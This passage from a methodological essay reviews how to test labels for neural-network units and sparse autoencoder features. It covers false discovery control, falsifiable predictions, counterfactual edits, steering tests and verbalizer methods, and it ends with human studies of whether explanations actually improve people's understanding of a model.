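| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | accept | accept | reject |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | accept | reject | reject |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | accept | reject | reject |

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate by another method. Each feature gets an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff, that correlates with the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the outcome. A classifier then predicts sentiment from the features and their knockoffs. The method selects a feature if it contributes much more to the prediction than its knockoff does. The number of knockoffs that outweigh their features by the same margin is an estimate of how many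 selections are due to chance. With the false discovery rate set at 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, so about 13 of the 129 may be false.

That guarantee holds only if the partners closely resemble the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a doubtful model for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations, which does not follow. A feature may have been left out because its link with sentiment was weak, or because it tracks something else, such as train times. Selection supports a link between a feature and sentiment, but it doesn't show that the feature fires on nothing else or that the model uses it.

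Trying many labels on one unit creates the same problem. If a useless label has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, and a researcher tries 20 unrelated useless labels, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she reports the best of 20 labels, the baseline must also use the best of 20 for each random unit.

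## Trying to prove a label wrong

A label can score well above every random baseline and still be worse than a rival that nobody tried. To find out, a researcher has to give the label a real chance to fail. She can do this in four steps:

1. Write the label as a prediction about inputs she has not yet run.
2. Name at least one rival label that predicts something different.
3. Say in advance which result would count against the label.
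4. Run the test on new inputs.

### The label as a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue for this approach in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They say the field relies too heavily on intuition, and that a striking picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. One of their examples is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights were reset. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network at all. People's eyes are also drawn to edges, so the maps looked right.

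Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim by rewriting one about selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing:

| Version | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | Such neurons could exist without mattering |
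| Average | If accuracy depends on selectivity, removing selective neurons should lower it | It has no rival |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on patterns spread across neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage | |

The label "apologies" for the email neuron starts near the top of this table. A rival label is that the neuron responds to the words "sorry" and "apologise", regardless of how they are used. The two labels lead to different predictions for "I should have called you, and that was my fault", which is an apology without either word, and "The garden is in a sorry state", which uses "sorry" without apologising. The researcher might therefore predict that the neuron will fire on at least nine in ten new apologies that contain neither word.

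She also has to decide how many messages to write and when to reject the label. Suppose she writes 20 and will reject the label if the neuron fires on 14 or fewer. If the neuron fires on 90 per cent of such apologies, she has about a 1 per cent chance of rejecting the label by bad luck. If it fires on only half of them, she has a 98 per cent chance of rejecting the label. If she instead writes ten messages and rejects the label at six or fewer, the chance of rejecting a good label is still about 1 per cent, but she would keep the bad one 17 per cent of the time.

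*Preregistration* means recording all this before the test, with a date, where others can see it. Without it, a researcher can make a failing label pass through many small choices. She can lower the activation that counts as firing, drop a few messages as ambiguous, or decide that "apologies" always meant "explicit apologies". Any of these may be reasonable, but if she makes them after seeing the activations, she can no longer tell whether the label passed or she adjusted the test to fit it. She can revise a label that fails, but then she needs 20 new messages to test it.

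Preregistration does not supply a good rival label. In the earlier odds calculation for "legal text" and "formal writing", ten successful tests left the odds unchanged because both labels predicted the results, and preregistering the tests would not have changed that.

### Semantic match and the zebra crossing

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, turned the same idea into a measurement. They start with the example of a doctor who uses a network to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. The explanations highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. She knows fatty liver as a condition, so she assumes the network has learned to detect it, although the highlighting shows only which parts of the scan the network used.

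Their procedure applies to *feature attribution*, which gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The user first writes a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A specifies the inputs the hypothesis covers and B describes the explanation she expects. In their example, a network sorts pictures of roads into safe and dangerous. The hypothesis is that when a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the network gives considerable importance to the crossing. Someone has drawn boxes around the pedestrians and crossings, so A holds if a picture has at least one box of each kind. B defines "considerable importance" as at least 80 per cent of the total contribution falling inside the box around the crossing.

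Three numbers then describe how well the hypothesis does. *Validity* is the share of pictures meeting A that also meet B:

validity = P(B | A).

*Coherence* measures how closely the explanations resemble each other. The user picks one explanation that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference and computes the median distance of the explanations from it, so a small distance means high coherence. *Discrimination* measures how well distance from the reference separates the pictures that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

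In a made-up example, two networks each receive five pictures containing a pedestrian and a crossing. The distance between two explanations is the difference in how much of each explanation the crossing accounts for, and the reference is the picture where the crossing accounts for 85 per cent.

| | Crossing's share in each picture | Validity | Median distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 95%, 85%, 78%, 76%, 74% | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
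| Second network | 95%, 85%, 30%, 20%, 5% | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Validity is the same for both networks. But the first relies on the crossing in every picture, and three pictures fail only because the user set the threshold at 80 per cent rather than 70. The second behaves in two quite different ways, and the user should find out what the last three pictures have in common.

One of the paper's experiments shows why validity needs to appear beside the other two numbers. A network judged whether the red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the others, and was right 91.5 per cent of the time. Cinà and colleagues tested one hypothesis that the answer is right and the red shape receives at least 10 per cent of the contribution, and another that the answer is right and the shape receives less than 5 per cent. No picture can satisfy both, yet both hypotheses did well on median distance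 and AUC.

The correct answer depends only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest shape. Together these generally received less than half of the contribution, which Cinà and colleagues take as proof that the network relies on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because they added up contributions over whole areas regardless of sign, so many tiny, meaningless contributions from the background could outweigh a few large ones on the shapes. They also acknowledge that the procedure gives no reliable information about a network if the attributions misrepresent it.

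A unit's label avoids that last problem, because B becomes "the unit fires", which anyone with access to the network can check directly. A is now harder to establish. A zebra crossing has a box around it, but whether an email is an apology is a judgement, so blinded raters should make it before anyone looks at the activations. The validity of "if the message is an apology, the unit fires" is the label's precision. The researcher also needs to test the reverse hypothesis, "if the unit fires, the message is an apology", whose validity is the label's recall. Coherence is still useful, because if half of all apologies pass the threshold, the unit may respond moderately to all of them or strongly to one kind, and in the second case the label should be narrower.

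### Writing new inputs that should make the unit fire

The tests in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* are close to step four, but they don't use the label. A language model writes ten new texts that imitate a feature's activating examples, and *sensitivity* is the share of those texts on which the feature fires. Low sensitivity means the feature responds to only some of the texts that seem to belong to its concept.

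The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on more than half of their new texts, but 82 (about 6 per cent) did not, and 23 (about 2 per cent) fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24.

A feature could also fail because the new texts were poor imitations of its real examples. To check this, annotators compared individual texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 new texts that had not made the feature fire as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 texts that had. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as unrelated or only weakly related. The blinding is important because the annotators included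 at least one of the researchers.

One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. When an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may not fire on algebra, because the algebra feature already covers it. The label "mathematics" then fits every text on which the feature fires, so it would pass any test that used only those texts. Larger SAEs have room for more of these specialised features, and their average sensitivity was lower, between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000.

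These averages probably make the features look better than they are. The researchers kept only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest SAEs, the second condition alone excluded 79 per cent of the features. The remaining features were the common, simple ones.

To test a label, the researcher has to give the writer the label without the examples, then compare the resulting texts with texts written from the examples. If only the texts written from the examples activate the feature, the label is wrong. If neither set does, the feature itself is inconsistent, and there may be no short label that describes it. In preliminary trials, the researchers found that adding automatic labels to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to labels that are sometimes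 too general and imprecise.

Like any positive test, this one can support claim (a) but not claim (b), that the unit fires on nothing else.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

New inputs often differ from the old ones in several ways. Apologies tend to be short and polite and to mention the sender, so a unit that responds to any of these traits would fit the label "apology" fairly well on a new batch. Using a pair of inputs that differ only in the labelled property removes these alternative explanations.

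Making these pairs is harder for photographs than for text. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to build two sets. For synCUB, the model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and left its pose and background unchanged. The researchers kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs. For synCOCO, the model removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from a busy scene. This failed much more often, usually because part of the object remained, and the researchers kept 2,534 of 9,000 pairs after checking by hand.

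They first used ordinary annotated photographs to match each attribute to as many as three SAE features whose combined firings fit the annotations best. For each edited pair, they then checked whether the matched features switched on or off. Let Δ_add be the share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Let Δ_rem be the same quantity for the removed attribute. Their *TAPAScore* is

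TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose the editor turns solid breasts into spotted ones in 100 pictures. The "spotted" features switch on in 40 pictures and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The "solid" features switch off in 30 and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. Features that don't respond to the edit, or that switch on and off at random, score about 0.

SAEs with random weights scored close to 0, as they should. Among trained SAEs, a better match with the annotations didn't always mean a better response to the edits. For TopK SAEs, the match with the bird annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. In the scenes with objects, the match and the TAPAScore were nearly unrelated across SAEs, and when each concept had only one feature, they were negatively correlated.

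A feature may match the label "red wings" only because it detects cardinals. Annotated photographs can't expose this error, so researchers need to edit a picture to change the wing colour while keeping the species the same.

Klotz and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the pairs are faulty, because in a blind recheck of synCUB, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent of the edits that the automatic filter had passed. An editor can also leave traces unrelated to the attribute that change a network's activations. Klotz and colleagues report that features matched to unedited attributes stayed stable, which partly addresses this problem.

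For the email neuron, a researcher can write the pairs herself:

- "I lost your keys. I'm so sorry."
- "You lost your keys. I'm so sorry."

The first message is an apology and the second expresses sympathy, but only one word differs. The neuron's activation on "sorry" should be lower in the second message if it tracks apologies, and about equal in both if it tracks the word itself. The word that differs has to come before "sorry" because a model that predicts the next word processes text from left to right, so the activation on "sorry" can't depend on anything after it.

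### Coffee and coffins

A researcher can also look for inputs that activate the unit but don't fit its label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this by hand for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using labels from Neuronpedia's automated interpretability.

One feature in layer 18 has the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", which mostly fits. The feature fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter" or "crema". When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

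A different feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee". It fires on the letters "coff", which the model reads as a single token, so it also fires on "coffin". The top examples probably didn't reveal this, since most words that start with "coff" are about coffee. Ronge and colleagues turned this feature down while the model continued a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", the word it used without the change. We would expect this result if the label were "the letters coff", but not from "references to coffee".

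Turning the feature down in a story about breakfast would have been a much weaker test. The model would presumably have written less about coffee, which both labels predict. In many steering demonstrations, a researcher similarly amplifies a "coffee" feature, sees coffee in the output, and counts this as evidence for the label.

Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as responding to Morocco also fired on other words containing "mor". Another, labelled as responding to "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired just as readily on a camera's exposure setting. These cases are hand-picked, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the study can't show how common such labels are. Still, a few minutes with a dictionary can expose some of them. Because many tokens are fragments of words, "it responds to this string of letters"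 is a reasonable alternative to almost any label in a language model.

### Changing the unit and watching the model

The casket result is also relevant to claim (c), that the model uses the unit in the way the label suggests. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed testing every label both on the inputs that make a neuron fire and on the neuron's effects. To test the effects, they replaced a neuron's value on one input with its value on another and checked whether the output changed as the label implied. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even for the labels with the highest confidence, the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

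If removing a neuron has no effect, the network may still have been using it, because other neurons may do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it, the network recognised sentiment almost as well as before. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos took a different approach, penalising neurons during training for responding selectively to particular classes of image. The networks performed about as well, and sometimes better. This shows that a network can do without such neurons, but an ordinary network that has them may still use them.

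An effect that does appear can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 about changes along a direction, where a researcher alters many neurons together. A network with three hidden units, similar to their toy example, illustrates the problem. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it.

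| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, direction set to its value for 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A researcher studies the direction that combines the first two units equally. Their sum is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5, so the direction tracks the input perfectly. She runs the network on 1 and adds 2 to each of the two units, which raises their sum to 5. The output changes to 5, as if the input had been 5. She seems to have found the direction that carries the input's value to the output.

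She hasn't, because the network normally sends the value through the third unit, which she never touched. Her direction combines a unit that tracks the input but affects nothing with a unit that affects the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in a real language model. To detect it, they drop the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Here only the second unit remains. It is 0 for both inputs, so swapping its value has no effect.

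Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition is too broad. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

Even if the objection to the definition is right, the toy example still shows a risk. In the example, the intervention put the network in a state that no input produces, with the second unit at 2. Keeping the direction's value within its normal range would not have prevented this, since 5 is a normal value for the sum, so a researcher also has to look at the individual units. The risk is greatest when a computer has searched for a direction because changing it alters the output. A single neuron involves no such search,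 but an SAE feature is a direction across many neurons, so it can mix a part that tracks the concept with a part that changes the output.

When a label is tested by steering, the steering strength also needs to be fixed in advance. Someone who tries ten strengths until the text looks right has in effect run ten tests and reported only one. Ronge and colleagues amplified their features by coefficients ranging from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for the list feature, and found that the results depended on the feature, the layer and the coefficient.

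### Do descriptions in words escape the problem?

Some newer systems don't use fixed labels. Instead, a second language model, the *verbalizer*, receives activations from the model under study and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. These answers can be much more detailed than a label like "apologies". But the verbalizer may be able to infer the input text from the activations. It could then use the broad knowledge of the world from its own training to give a sensible answer that reveals nothing about the model under study.

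Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They use "privileged information" to mean what one can learn from a model's internal state but not from its input and output. They studied two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts the activation from a single token into the verbalizer. LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, then inserts the activations from all tokens. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of model only the input text and the question. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, and the table shows the average share of correct answers.

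| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline, although earlier researchers had used these questions to show that verbalizers work. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary language model given only the reconstruction did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on these questions by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

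To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. It learned the facts, but neither verbalizer answered any of the questions correctly. This result alone isn't conclusive, because the activations the verbalizers received may not have contained the facts. The researchers then reversed the experiment, training the verbalizers on the invented people and giving them activations from a model that had not been trained on them. A faithful description would have contained none of the facts. The verbalizers still gave the answers from the biographies between 12 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question, so those answers came from the verbalizers' own training.

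In Li and colleagues' experiments, putting the description into sentences made it harder to identify where an answer came from. They tested only two methods, mostly with factual questions, on models of about eight billion weights. Larger or differently trained verbalizers may do better, but Anthropic warns that its own translator may invent details, which suggests that the problem persists.

The four steps apply to a free-text description as they do to a label, but the rival explanations should always include the possibility that the verbalizer is guessing from the text. To test this, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the verbalizer and the target model answer differently when they read the same input, then giving the verbalizer the target's activations. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer, it has probably learned something from the activations. If it keeps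 its own answer, it is guessing from the text.

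## Testing whether people understand the concept

Even a label that no test has refuted can mislead the people who read it. The label "apologies" was true, but the colleague who took it to mean that the email model detects regret got both of his predictions wrong. Claim (d) is that a person who reads the label understands what the model has learned, so a researcher has to test it on readers.

"Understanding" can mean four things here. The colleague may feel that he understands the neuron. He may be able to state its label. He may be able to predict whether it will fire on a message he hasn't seen. He may be able to use what he knows, for instance to find messages the model will handle badly. People can easily have one without the others. Anyone can repeat the label "apologies" after hearing it once, and someone who has sorted hundreds of messages may predict well without being able to say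 how.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote out step by step how one part's movement causes the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

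In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Later researchers also found it in experts and children. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The experiment compares two ratings of how well people feel they understand something, and the lower second rating is not necessarily accurate. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence, rather than from people discovering a gap in what they know about zips.

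*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion may arise partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A researcher who regularly uses an "apologies" feature to search transcripts could make the same mistake and come to feel that she knows what makes it fire. Nobody in these experiments rated a unit in a neural network, but a label is a short fact about a mechanism, and people are worst at judging their knowledge of mechanisms. A quick way to check her understanding would be to ask her to write down which messages should make the feature fire strongly, weakly and not at all.

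### Does the feeling indicate anything?

The philosopher Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists should not treat the feeling as a sign that an explanation is true. His argument has four steps:

1. People accept an explanation, and stop looking for a better one, when it gives them a sense of understanding.
2. That sense is a kind of confidence, strengthened by hindsight.
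3. Confidence and hindsight both mislead people in a consistent direction.
4. The sense of understanding is therefore no evidence of truth unless the explanation is accurate for other reasons.

For the third step, Trout cites an experiment in which people named the more frequent causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, though they should have been right 99 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right between 85 and 90 per cent of the time. In another study, people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked months later to recall their estimates, 84 per cent remembered them as more accurate than they were.

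Hindsight bias is a particular danger when judging labels. Once someone has read "apologies", the top ten messages look so obviously like apologies that she believes she would have chosen the same label. She can test this by writing her own label before she reads the proposed one.

Trout concedes that the feeling also accompanies some excellent explanations. Darwin found natural selection "so satisfactory", but the physician Galen was presumably just as satisfied when he attributed melancholy to black bile. De Regt (2004), in *Making Sense of Understanding*, rejects Trout's argument and defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* replies that de Regt misreads Trout, who never dismissed understanding itself. The dispute is less important for testing labels than it looks, because both philosophers, according to *An Inferential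 Model of Scientific Understanding*, identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

The feeling of understanding can still be a useful guide in some conditions. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations. Trout also mentions a study in which rigorous, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he thinks scientists rarely get anything like it.

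Researchers who study units have an advantage because the network's activations are recorded. A researcher can predict whether the email neuron will fire on a message, state her confidence, and look up the answer seconds later. After a few hundred predictions, she can check whether about nine in ten of those she made with 90 per cent confidence were right. If so, her confidence is informative, at least for messages like the ones she practised on.

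### Choosing between two inputs

In the usual prediction test, a person studies inputs that activate a unit, then sees two new inputs and picks the one they think will activate it more. Someone who guesses will be right about half the time. With 20 pairs, a person needs at least 15 right answers to make guessing an unlikely explanation, since a guesser scores that high only about 2 per cent of the time.

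Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), ran this test on 767 units from nine image networks. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least. They then chose between two new photographs, in the standard version one from each extreme of the unit's activation range.

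With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, their accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5k, where k is the share of trials on which they know it, so 80 per cent accuracy means they knew the answer on only 60 per cent of trials. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network. Larger networks and networks trained on more data were no easier to interpret, and none was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

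Zimmermann and colleagues then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with real photographs as examples, and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. High accuracy on a unit in the original task did not reliably predict high accuracy in the harder one. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong ones, so there was no obvious reason to expect the units to behave differently just below the peak. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly without learning much about its ordinary behaviour.

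Scores on even the easy version overstate what participants learned. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for two of the networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, keeping the least activating examples but replacing the most activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. If the least activating images all show corn, for example, a person can reject the new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

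ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent in 2023 and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. The 2026 paper subtracts the new baselines from these figures and concludes that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. This reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction. Suppose instead that a person can solve a trial by elimination, by recognising what the unit responds to, or by guessing, and that the first two are independent. For ResNet-50, people then solve 20 per cent of trials by elimination and 66 per cent by at least one of these two methods, so they recognise the concept on about 57 per cent of trials. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 also gives about 57 per cent. The control experiment shows that elimination inflates the scores, but it doesn't show which network is easier to understand.

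### Pointing and describing

For their main study, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues designed tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They compared SAE features from six image networks. Two had learned from photographs with class labels. The other four were *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many purposes. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers tested the three features that mattered most to each network's answer. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks.

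Every participant saw a feature's synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps marking where. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature fired in a new photograph. The score depends on how strongly a heatmap marks the clicked spot, and a score of 50 corresponds to the photograph's average. In the other task, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate program then measured how well each description matched the nine photographs (plausibility, where chance is 0.19) and how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

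| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (class labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (class labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of matching size, on all three measures of understanding. A network's accuracy at classifying images did not predict how understandable its features were. This agrees with the 2023 finding that better networks are not easier to interpret, although that finding was about neurons and this one is about SAE features.

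The confidence column bears on Trout's argument. People felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst and described least consistently. The paper concludes that a model can feel more interpretable than it is, and it shows individual features that people named confidently but wrongly. However, DINOv2 is the only clear exception. Among the other five networks, confidence follows the same order as the clicking scores, except for CLIP and ViT-S. The data support only a modest conclusion, since there are six networks and their average confidence differs by just 0.3 points. Confidence roughly tracked understanding for most networks but failed badly for one, and people could not have identified that network from their confidence alone.

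Neither task fully tests a label. Participants clicked on photographs in which the feature was important, so they never had to decide whether it would fire at all. Someone who thinks a feature for dogs and cats responds only to dogs will click on the dog and score well. A person who always clicked on the most prominent object might also score above 50, so that rule would be a stricter baseline. Plausibility scoring compares a description with the photographs that activate a feature most strongly. This kind of comparison made "song titles" look right for neuron 221. The program that scored plausibility was also a version of CLIP, one of the networks under study, though six alternative scorers gave similar results.

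### Does an explanation add anything?

When people predict well after seeing an explanation, the explanation may not be the reason. To test whether it helped, researchers need to compare them with people who receive no explanation or a meaningless one.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used meaningless explanations, which they call placebo explanations. Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that estimate the price of holiday flats in New York. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the second was less accurate. Participants saw bar charts of how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, counted towards an estimate, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate. The bars came from a simple model (ridge or lasso regression),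 from SHAP, which divides a complex model's estimate among its inputs, or from a random number generator.

| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People who saw random bars chose correctly more often than those who saw bars from ridge regression. Dinu and colleagues suspect that those who saw random bars picked whichever model showed the smaller error on the example, although the instructions told them not to. That rule is right on five of the ten examples with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which fits the 49.5 and 60.2 per cent closely. SHAP's 69.5 per cent is about nine percentage points above the placebo. Without the placebo group, a reader would compare it with 50 per cent and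 credit SHAP with a gain of almost 20 points. Nine points is still a gain, so the experiment does not show that explanations are useless. It also tested whether people could use an explanation to choose a model, and they might fail at that even if they understood both models.

For a more demanding comparison, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also partly indicated the species, and the network learned to use both. Because the researchers could change any attribute on its own, they could measure which ones affected the network's answers. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time.

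One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's answer and how certain it was. Another saw *counterfactuals*, series of pictures altered step by step to change the network's answer. A third saw concepts that a program had found in the network, each shown as example pictures with highlighted regions. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 participants who remained after exclusions.

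| | Overall | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid. They helped people notice that colour mattered, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some participants wrongly concluded that the background mattered too. People did worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing, so the concepts must have misled them. Many participants expected a relevant attribute to be fully highlighted every time, and they could not tell from a highlighted animal whether its colour or its shape mattered.

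These results would be easy to read as a general verdict against explanations, but other experiments found clear benefits. González and colleagues' participants predicted a language model's choices far better when they saw highlighted words. The most informative mixed result comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), who tested heatmaps on image classifiers with 1,150 participants. People studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without any heatmaps, and went through this three times. Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevented people from reading the answer off them. The measure of usefulness is

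utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

so a value of 1 means that the explanations added nothing.

In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People correctly predicted its answers 62 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 82 per cent with the best kind, GradCAM, averaged over the three tests, which gives a utility of 1.34. In the second, the classifier separated two families of leaves that most people cannot tell apart, and the best heatmaps raised people's accuracy in predicting its answers from 75 to 85 per cent. In the third, the classifier often confused two species of fox, and none of the six kinds of heatmap helped people predict its answers.

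The 2022 paper suggests that heatmaps show which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which property of that part matters. For huskies and wolves, knowing the part is enough, because snow looks nothing like a wolf. For foxes, a bright patch over the ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which fits this account, though three tasks are too few to establish it. They also found that the heatmaps that did best on a standard measure of faithfulness were not the most useful to people. Testing an explanation alone is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether people understand it.

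### Concepts without words

Stating the label is the easiest of the four abilities to check, but some learned concepts may have no label. People have such concepts too. Trout describes experiments in which participants heard recorded words over several days and later recognised words faster and more accurately when a familiar voice spoke them. They had learned the details of each voice without noticing. Trout counts this ability to recognise something as a form of understanding, although it came with no description and no feeling of having understood anything.

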